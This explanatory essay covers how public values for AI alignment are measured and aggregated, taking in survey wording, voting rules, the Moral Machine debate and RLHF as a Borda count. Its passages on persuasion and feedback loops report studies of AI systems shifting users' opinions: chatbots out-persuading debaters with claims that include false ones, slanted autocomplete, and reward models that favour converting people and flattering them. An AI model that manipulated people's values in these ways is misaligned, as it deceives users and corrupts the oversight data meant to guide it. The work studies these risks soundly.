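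Even the units on the form can affect the result. Conitzer adds a third harm, the clearing of forest, and combines three people's answers by choosing the consistent set of rates with the smallest total distance from what they said. The resulting rate between rubbish and petrol is 1.5 when the form measures forest in square metres, but 2 when it uses square centimetres, even though people's views are the same. Changing the unit shrinks the numbers in the forest answers, so they no longer dominate the total distance. Conitzer removes the effect of units by taking logarithms first, which makes the gap between 1 and 2 count the same as the gap between 1,000 and 2,000.

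### Leaving an option off the list

Baum says designers can rig measurement by restricting the available options or asking loaded questions. The health official from the kidney example could restrict the options even if the law required her to count only first choices. In the table, the same 100 people vote on different lists of policies. A list of two gives the same result as the earlier head-to-head comparison.

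| Policies on the ballot | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 34, B 33, C 33 | A |
| A and C | C 66, A 34 | C |
| A and B | B 51, A 49 | B |
| B and C | B 51, C 49 | B |

Leaving policy B off the ballot changes the winner, even though B loses when all three policies are listed. A narrowly wins the three-way vote, but all 33 of B's supporters prefer C to A, so without B, C beats A by 66 to 34. The official can defend leaving B off by pointing out that doctors cannot predict exactly how many years a patient will gain. Anyone who saw only the final figures would think that the public overwhelmingly favoured C. She can make any of the three policies win by choosing which ones to list, without changing the voting rule or the wording. Under some rules, adding options, such as near-duplicates of a rival policy, can also change the winner.

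### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to measure public values for a machine was a website about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car that could not avoid killing someone. They chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another.

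Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and a program drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities. The scenes varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, and staying on course or swerving. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often users spared characters with one attribute than with its opposite, averaging over everything else in the scene. Users spared young characters more often than old ones, by 49 percentage points.

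The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that refused to favour children would have to explain itself, and would face a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child, but they did not say that governments must follow the public on this.

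The researchers also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence. Users in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. Users in countries with more economic inequality treated people of high and low status more unequally.

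Visitors chose to take part, so the sample did not represent any country's population, and Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. They also found that the national differences matched known cultural and economic ones, which suggests that the answers were not just noise. But users had to choose which group would die and could not tell the car to ignore age or sex, and a larger sample would not have removed that limit.

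### The dispute over equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what people would choose if they could say that cars should treat lives equally. After exclusions, the study had 2,352 participants, from samples built to resemble the American and British populations, randomly divided into two groups. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

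In the first group, which had to choose whom to save, 87.7% chose to save women. When the second group was also given the option of equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's overall pattern with only 1,129 people, so the difference probably came from the extra option rather than from who took part.

Bigman and Gray also point to features that the Moral Machine left out, such as race. If its designers had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars. The results depend heavily on which features designers include, because including a feature invites people to discriminate by it, while omitting it leaves designers unable to learn whether people would.

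Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, accept that the method affects the result but object to the new wording. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equal treatment, did not. One could describe equal treatment just as accurately by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), though 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

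Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The change in wording may explain much of the fall, but some of it could reflect who answered. The first study used British and American participants from Prolific, while the second used Americans from MTurk.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 decisions, some users went on to a page with nine sliders, where they could set how much each factor should matter. A slider in the middle meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most users still favoured the young. Social status was the only factor on which users' slider settings clearly conflicted with their earlier choices.

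Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled people's answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at the sliders that users had moved. This makes the bias a less likely explanation for the pattern but doesn't rule it out, because those users had also started from suggested positions.

The two teams' results differ less than their argument suggests. On sex, fitness and social status, people mostly want equal treatment when they have a way to say so. On age, the results do differ. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users clearly favoured children. Awad and colleagues accept that people may not have settled preferences for any method to find. Someone could also want cars to ignore age but still save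 the child when forced to choose. A company could cite millions of decisions to justify cars that spare children, or a survey of two national populations to justify cars that ignore age.

### When people cannot decide

A person may also have no answer to give. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares people's judgements with those of nine language models. Each question described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, with one kidney available. When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose this fairly often across all the scenarios, while the models hardly ever did.

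The researchers then gave the models four other ways to avoid choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. The wording somewhat affected two of the models, but no model was undecided often. Each model's answers also varied less than answers from different people. When flipping a coin wasn't an option, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the models in that comparison. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

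The human answers came mainly from Western, educated populations, and real kidney allocation involves medical facts that the questions left out. The finding still matters to anyone who wants to save money by surveying a language model instead of the public, because the results would show more certainty and agreement than the public has. Training on people's real answers only partly solves this. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. When a coin flip was allowed, training raised the share of decisions the best model predicted from 45% to 66%. The trained models were now often undecided, but mostly in cases where the person had made a choice. They missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had been undecided.

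The models matched people closely when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often went against the majority when people were divided. A company could therefore make its model appear to follow public values by testing it mainly on easy cases.

Designers also need to know why people are undecided. Someone who thinks both patients deserve the kidney equally might be content with a lottery, while someone who wants more information might object to one. A survey that forces them to pick a patient makes their answers look the same as firm opinions, but if the designers drop undecided answers, the people who found the question easy decide the result.

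### Checks for an honest designer

The simplest check on wording is a *split-sample test*, in which designers randomly give half the participants one version of a question and half another. Both halves come from the same pool, which avoids the problem with comparing Bigman and Gray's first two studies. With 1,000 people in each half, a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points is unlikely to arise by chance, so an effect of 16 points would be easy to detect. With 50 in each half, as in the kidney example, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points.

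If both versions of the question share a slant, the test won't detect it. Designers can reduce that risk by asking supporters of rival policies to write one version each. If the winning policy changes with the wording, the designers should report both results and not claim a public mandate for either policy.

Surveys should also offer an "equal" or "undecided" answer wherever a person could reasonably hold that view. Designers should test the wording of this option, since Awad and colleagues complained that Bigman and Gray had made equality sound too attractive. People who do have an opinion may choose this answer because it is easier, so it helps to ask those who choose it why they did. Designers should decide how to count these answers before they see any.

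The last check is to publish the questions, the options and the rules for analysis before the results come in. Bigman and Gray did part of this by registering in advance which participants they would exclude. In their first study, 647 people, more than a fifth of the sample, failed at least one attention check. If the researchers had chosen the rule afterwards, a critic could have suspected them of removing inconvenient answers. They also released their materials and data, which let others examine the wording.

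If the questions were published early, the health official could still leave policy B off the ballot, but the policy's supporters would find out while there was still time to put it back before the vote.

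## Changing people's values before they are asked

If the health official cannot change the questions, she can still try to influence the people who will answer them. Under the Borda count, policy C beat policy B by 115 points to 102, and 18 of the hundred voters ranked C first, B second and A last. Suppose that in the year before the vote she persuades seven of those 18 that B is better than C. Each of the seven then swaps the two policies on the ballot, which gives B a point and takes one from C, so B wins by 109 to 108. Seven fake ballots would also have made B win, but an identity check might have caught them. With persuasion, every voter is real, the questions are fair and everybody answers honestly, so the vote measures people's values accurately even though the official has changed the result.

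### From argument to force

Ways of changing people's values differ in how much freedom they leave a person to examine the case and reject it. Argument and education leave the most freedom. Baum thinks people do not start with fixed moral views and need open debate to refine them, so he counts this kind of manipulation as a healthy part of democracy. If the official published good evidence that policy B saves more years of life, and seven people changed their minds, few would object.

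Advertising leaves less freedom, because it can work by repetition and mood as well as by reasons. It affects what people do as well as how they vote, so designers cannot avoid its influence by observing behaviour instead of holding a ballot. Disinformation gives people false reasons. A voter who is falsely told that transplants into long-waiting patients nearly always fail may drop policy A without any change in what she cares about, and she might return to it if she learned the truth. Subjugation, "re-education" and forced assimilation leave the least freedom, because people may be unable to refuse. Baum objects that the worse methods favour whoever has the most money, the most political control or the fewest scruples, when the better argument ought to win. Counting people's answers does not show which of these methods influenced them.

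People also lower their hopes without anyone persuading them. Philosophers say people have *adaptive preferences* when they have learned to want less because they have had to live with less. Baum borrows an example from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, that of poor people who have adapted to their poverty. Similarly, a kidney patient who has given up on a transplant may honestly say in a survey that she is content to wait. An AI that follows her answer will leave her waiting, which benefits whoever was responsible for the long waiting list.

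*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) extends the worry to search engines and writing tools. It argues that if these tools favour dominant viewpoints, existing social arrangements will come to look inevitable and people will stop imagining that they could change them. The paper supports this with argument rather than experiment, and the claim would be hard to test with an ordinary survey because people mostly report wanting things they think are possible.

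Most writers on AI and social choice treat people's values as fixed. Baum cites Russell's brief discussion of *preference engineering*, the deliberate shaping of what people want, as an exception. A machine could also shape what people want without anyone planning it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, repeats his earlier warning that training a system to satisfy people's future preferences will reward it for making those preferences easier to satisfy.

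### How far a conversation moves people

Changing many minds by conversation used to take many skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans do. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Across all four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

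The researchers tried to give the human debaters a good chance against the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows each human group's effect compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over each human group, in points on the 100-point scale.

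| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

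The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Both humans and AI tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. When more of a partner's claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

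Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A two-point effect months after one short chat is still surprising. But the researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and they don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

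The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

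These experiments measured policy opinions and one action that took little effort, but they did not directly measure values. Someone who starts supporting a policy because a chatbot listed survival statistics may still have the same values. An AI that collects votes on policies would be affected either way, because her vote has changed. An AI that asked about her underlying values might be harder to influence, but these studies did not test that.

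### Influence from a writing assistant

A writing assistant can shift opinions without appearing to argue for anything. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

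After writing with an assistant that favoured social media, 45% of participants said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant critical of social media shifted opinions about as far the other way. These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They asked for opinions in the same session, so they couldn't tell how long the shift lasted. Even when the assistant contradicted their opinion, only 30% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

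A newer study by several of the same researchers used harder topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In one, suggestions in favour of standardised testing in schools shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Showing people the same arguments as a plain list had less effect.

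Weeks before the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. The researchers again measured only the short-term effect.

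*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People who write with an assistant spend much of their effort judging its suggestions and less on coming up with ideas. They feel in full control because they can edit every word. But they can't reject or improve an argument that never appears on the screen, just as the kidney voters couldn't choose a policy that the official had left off the ballot.

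Consulting a large group is attractive partly because individual oddities might balance out. But Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that large numbers of people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's views. Averaging people's answers doesn't remove this shift, because a popular assistant pushes all its users in the same direction, while rival campaigners push in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

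### When a system learns from people it has changed

An AI system can also change the values that its developers later collect. Suppose the health service offers the public an assistant that explains the kidney policies. Every year, the service retrains the assistant on what users say and how they rate its answers.

1. At the start, 51 people in a hundred prefer policy B to policy A. Answers that favour B get slightly better ratings, so training makes them more common.
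2. People use the assistant for a year, and one in ten of policy A's supporters comes round to B.
3. The health service asks everyone again and finds, correctly, that about 56 people prefer B.
4. The developers train the next version on those answers. If it converts people at the same rate, B has about 60 supporters after the second year and 64 after the third.

A bare majority has become a clear majority, even if nobody involved intended it. The developers would also see ratings rise because users agree with the assistant more than they did, which would look like an improvement in the product. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that nobody returns to their earlier view. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, so a real loop would probably depend on people using the assistant regularly.

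Researchers have tested parts of this loop. One experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested judgements of faces rather than values. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answers in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and in almost none where it agreed.

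None of these experiments shows that such influence has changed the values built into a deployed system. To show this, a researcher would need to know what people valued before they used the system and compare them with a similar group who did not use it. She would also need evidence that the changed answers went into training and altered the next version's behaviour, which an outsider would struggle to get without the developer's help.

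### Which self to serve

Even a developer who could see the whole loop would have to decide whether the AI should follow people's old values or their new ones. This question doesn't arise in the usual mathematical model of training an AI, which uses a single *reward function*, a rule that scores each action by how well it satisfies the person. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the scoring depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

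In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and a system can either show him some or leave him alone. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further showing at +100. Suppose leaving him alone always scores zero, and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times.

| Whose judgement counts | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
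| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it serves the man he was, and convert him if it serves either of the others. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no course of action is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a result for simple cases with two states of mind and no way back. If the changed person would be more satisfied in the long run than the unchanged one could ever be, a system that plans far enough ahead scores best by changing him. (RLHF is closer to the bottom row, since people rate an answer after reading it, which also gives flattery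 a chance to work.)

Always serving a person's original values can trap them, even though it seems the safe choice. If Bob had been a believer when the system first measured his values, it would keep him one and pull him back if he started to have doubts. Serving original values can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

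The mathematics also cannot show whether the influence is good. If Bob were a boy who hates his first piano lessons and later loves playing, the numbers could be the same, but most people would want the system to persist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. These include the self a person would have become without the AI, and an idealised self of the kind that Yudkowsky's scheme relies on. They find that each either risks rewarding influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be much use. The most careful option lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as with no system at all. That system does nothing in Bob's case because the two Bobs disagree.

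A system that combines many people's values has this problem with each person. In the kidney vote, policy C wins if the AI uses the values voters held before the official's campaign, and policy B wins if it uses the values they held afterwards.

### Protecting the values before measuring them

The obvious defence is to pick the earlier date and record what people value before they use the system. The second autocomplete experiment did this, so the researchers could see how each person's opinions changed. But an AI permanently based on an early record would always serve the original Bob, ignoring everything people learn later, including from good arguments. It would also preserve any adaptive preferences people already had. And opinions that AI hasn't influenced are becoming scarce, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

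Asking repeatedly lets people change their minds and reveals shifts that do not last. If the health service asked again some months after the official's campaign, much of the campaign's effect might have faded. But a loop like the assistant's constantly renews its influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a person whom a system has already changed may ask to stay that way.

Designers learn more from repeated surveys if some people, chosen at random, have not used the assistant or have used one with a different slant. This works like the split-sample test, but varies the assistant instead of the wording. The ten-point gap that Jakesch and colleagues found, with about 500 people in each group, is too large to attribute to chance. Designers would need much larger groups to detect an effect as small as the one that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up.

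Giving participants balanced information is more attractive than giving them none, since people need facts to form a view. But designers can't rely on participants to judge the balance, because most users of a slanted assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable, and warnings did not help. Someone therefore has to check the claims beforehand. Giving each side equal space would also make sense, because the side that makes more claims has an advantage whether or not they are true, but this gives power to whoever decides what the sides are.

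Designers can also limit the AI that does the persuading. Holding an AI to human length and speed reduced its persuasiveness to that of a coached debater. That is still very persuasive, and an AI at human speed can hold thousands of conversations at once. The limit would also slow down an assistant that was only explaining something. Another option is to train systems to plan less far ahead, so that they gain nothing from slow campaigns to change people. Carroll and colleagues show that this stops some kinds of influence but encourages others, such as clickbait, which gets immediate clicks even though it later loses users' trust. Both limits apply only to systems the designers control. The health service could restrict its own assistant, but the official could use another one for her campaign.

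## Choosing the rule that combines the answers

Suppose the health official has run no campaign and the hundred people have honestly answered a fair question. She can still choose the rule that combines their rankings. First-choice voting gives her policy A, pairwise majorities give B, and the Borda count gives C, because each rule rewards a different kind of support.

### What each rule rewards

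The table shows how many people put each policy in each place.

| Policy | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 15 | 51 |
| B | 33 | 36 | 31 |
| C | 33 | 49 | 18 |

First-choice voting uses only the first column. It rewards the option with the largest group of firm supporters, however much everybody else dislikes it. Policy A wins even though 51 of the 100 people rank it last.

The Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable. C has one fewer first choice than A, but only 18 people rank it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects. It also repeats the classic criticism that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that divide people.

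Pairwise majority considers only which option wins each contest, not the margin. B wins both of its contests by 51 to 49, and the result would be the same if it had won both by a landslide. When the majorities form a cycle, designers need another rule to choose between the options. One such rule is the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of contests they win, although in a three-way cycle all three tie.

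Another approach, which philosophers associate with John Rawls, is to put the worst-off group first. The designers work out how well the worst-off group would do under each option, and choose the option where that result is best. Rankings don't contain enough information for this. Halpern and colleagues compare an output that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two are tied if the designers add up the benefits, but the equal split wins if they put the worst-off first. Applied strictly, this approach would also mean rejecting a large gain for 99 people to spare the hundredth a tiny loss. And it gives power to whoever defines the groups. Patients over 70 would probably be the worst-off group under policy B, but the calculation won't show that if the official groups patients by blood type.

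A veto protects minorities without requiring anyone to measure benefits. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should rule out before it chooses among the rest. In one of its schemes, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and rank it low enough for the group's size. With three policies, it takes more than a third of the voters to block the one they rank last. The 51 people who rank A last could block it if they all found it unacceptable. The 31 who rank B last and the 18 who rank C last are too few to block either. With ten policies, a little over a tenth of the voters could block their last choice. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that designers cannot give groups more blocking power than their share of the voters without sometimes leaving no option.

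The designers could also use a lottery. The simplest kind draws one ballot at random and follows its first choice, which gives A a 34% chance and B and C 33% each. This lets a small minority get its way occasionally. A *maximal lottery* sets the probabilities so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. If there is a pairwise-majority winner, it gets all the probability, so B would be certain to win the kidney vote. In Condorcet's three-person cycle, each option gets a third. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, though a patient who lost the draw might find the lottery just as arbitrary.

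### What Arrow proved

All of these rules have awkward results, so it is natural to look for a better one. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits what anyone can find. It applies when two or more people rank three or more options and a rule turns their rankings into one group ranking. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule handles every possible set of rankings and always produces a consistent order. If the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z.
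- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.
- No single person gets her way on every pair regardless of what the others think.

He proved that no rule can satisfy all four. Pairwise majority fails the first condition, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the third. It puts C ahead of B in the kidney vote, but without policy A, B beats C by 51 to 49, although no voter has changed her mind about either.

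*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's description of such requirements as "very mild conditions of reasonableness". The third is stricter than it looks, because it stops a rule from using people's rankings of other options to judge how much they care about the difference between X and Y. Someone who ranks two other options between X and Y may well care more about that difference than someone who ranks X and Y next to each other.

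The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee all four conditions for every set of ballots people might cast, but a particular vote can still give a consistent result. In the kidney vote, for example, the pairwise majorities give the order B, C, A. Cycles also cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as more or less cautious settings for a car, and each person prefers settings closer to her own ideal. The theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad, since designers can decide which condition matters least for the job.

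Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings. If people rate each option from 0 to 10 and the AI adds up the ratings, the total for a third option has no effect on whether A beats B. The other conditions hold too. But adding ratings assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Sen showed that the impossibility returns if designers can compare each person's ratings only with her other ratings. A third option may also still affect the contest between A and B, because people may adjust their ratings to the options on the list. Someone who rates A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0 might lower B to 0 if C were removed, so that she still uses the whole scale, and this would increase A's total relative to B's.

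### Weights and groups

The rules so far treat every ballot alike. Designers can also sort people into groups and combine the groups' decisions, which lets them gerrymander. Suppose the official must choose between policies A and C, and 66 of the 100 people prefer C. She divides them into five regions of 20, lets each region vote, and adopts the policy that wins most regions.

| Region | Prefer A | Prefer C | Region's choice |
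|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 19 | C |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | C |

Policy A wins three regions to two with 34% of the vote. The official achieves this by having A win three regions narrowly and wasting the votes of C's supporters in the other two. She can still truthfully say that she treated everybody the same, because the regions are equal in size and every ballot counts once.

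According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who want to represent disagreement typically cluster annotators by demographics or similar preferences, then train a separate reward model for each cluster. This can protect a minority whose views would otherwise disappear into an average. But if an AI system then gives each cluster one vote, whoever sets the number of clusters and the measure of similarity has the same power as an official who draws voting districts. Voters would find this harder to challenge than a strangely shaped district on a map, because few of them could inspect a clustering algorithm.

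Weights are simpler, and small ones can change the result. B beats A by 51 to 49 in the kidney vote, so giving A's supporters 5% more weight would raise A to 51.45 and make it win. Survey researchers routinely make larger corrections for groups that rarely answer, usually for good reasons. Baum considers it defensible to give everyone an equal say, and also to give more say to people with stronger views. In the kidney vote, one could argue for counting patients more heavily because they have the most at stake, or for counting them the same as everyone else because they may put their own case first.

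In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of an AI's development. They want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights so that a company cannot override the public with technical arguments. But the democratic imposition problem remains, because somebody must first decide how to weight the council's own votes.

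### The rule inside RLHF

Developers who use RLHF rarely hold a debate about voting rules, but their training method contains one. It usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for predicting the winner of a comparison. The reward model gives each output y a score r(y), and the formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y to z:

P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

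This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the formula becomes P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for y gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible.

The formula was meant for people who share one underlying view and make random errors. When people hold different views, training must still give each output one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the outputs by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the method's central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

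The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. The Borda score of an output y is the chance that a random person prefers y to a randomly drawn output. If the drawn output is y itself, the comparison counts as a tie. The argument has three steps.

1. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can improve the predictions. Calculus turns this into a condition on each output: its average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. So the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all outputs z equals the Borda score of y.
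2. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all outputs z. This is the win rate that the model predicts for any output with score t. Step 1 now says that the Borda score of y is f(r(y)), and f is the same function for every output.
3. σ increases as its input increases, so f does too. One output therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The formula's best overall fit to the kidney ballots gives scores of about −0.23 for policy A, 0.03 for B and 0.20 for C, with the average set at zero. The model then predicts that 54% of people prefer C to B, when in fact 51% prefer B. No set of scores could match all three contests.

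Developers can change the rule without noticing, because the step that changes it can look like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote, treating disagreement as noise. The reward model is then trained only on which output won each pair, and it ranks outputs by the number of pairs they won, as the Copeland rule does. B wins two pairs, C one and A none, so the winner changes from C to B.

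### Near-duplicates

The Borda count has a well-known weakness when the list contains near-copies of an option. Suppose the kidney ballot gains a slightly worse version of policy B, with the same rule but more paperwork, and everyone ranks it just below B. With four options, a first place earns three points. The table shows the new totals and what happens if somebody adds a worse version of A instead.

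| Option | Original ballot | With a copy of B | With a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 132 | **183** |
| B | 102 | **202** | 153 |
| C | **115** | 164 | 181 |
| The copy | – | 102 | 83 |

The copy of B gives B 100 extra points, one from each ballot, but gives C only 49, from the people who prefer C to B and therefore to the copy. The copy of A is more alarming because it makes A win, even though most people rank A last and it loses to both rivals in pairwise votes. In all three cases, first-choice voting would still choose A and pairwise majority would still choose B.

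A copy that people cannot tell from the original does less damage. If people split evenly between any two versions of B, it takes 14 copies to overturn C's lead, giving each version of B 802 points and C 801. Fourteen copies would be a lot for a ballot but not for a language model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig, who point out that elections have separate candidates while a language model's outputs form a vast continuous range. When developers sample outputs for people to compare, the same answer may turn up many times in different words. The reward model's scores can then depend on how often each answer happened to come up.

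Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, proposed giving less weight to outputs in crowded regions. Each output's weight depends on how much of the space of possible outputs lies closer to it than to any other output on the list. They proved that with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. But the developers still have to decide how to measure closeness, and a program may rate two answers as very similar even when they differ by the word "not".

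The proof also assumes that people respond to near-copies in nearly the same way. Making B and its copies share the weight of one policy cancels the effect of the 14 indistinguishable copies, so C wins again. But with the single inferior copy, B still beats C after the reweighting, because everyone prefers B to that copy. Someone rigging the comparison would therefore do better to add one obviously worse version of a favourite than many good ones.

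### When everyone agrees and the model does not

An unrestricted reward model never reverses a unanimous preference, because the Borda count doesn't. Real reward models can, because they have to score outputs that nobody has compared and so rely on features that many outputs share. As a crude example, suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length, and everyone ranks four answers in the same order: a thorough one of 1,000 words, a concise one of 100 words, a padded one of 200 words, and a blank page. The longer answer wins five of the six comparisons, so the model learns to favour length. It then scores the padded answer above the concise one, although everyone prefers the concise one.

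Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with any of the usual training formulas when the reward model adds up weighted features. Halpern and colleagues explain that training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons together, so the model may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit others that matter more to the total. Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to more complex reward models. These proofs show that reversals are possible but not that they are common, and a large reward model can use many more features than length. A developer could look for reversals by checking the pairs on which every annotator agreed, but would miss most of them if each pair had only one or two annotators.

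### How much welfare a comparison loses

A comparison records which output a person prefers but not how much the difference matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college and asks them whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its users are well off and would rather hear about something else. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 each gain 10, the net gain from including it is 120 units. But 80 of the 100 comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

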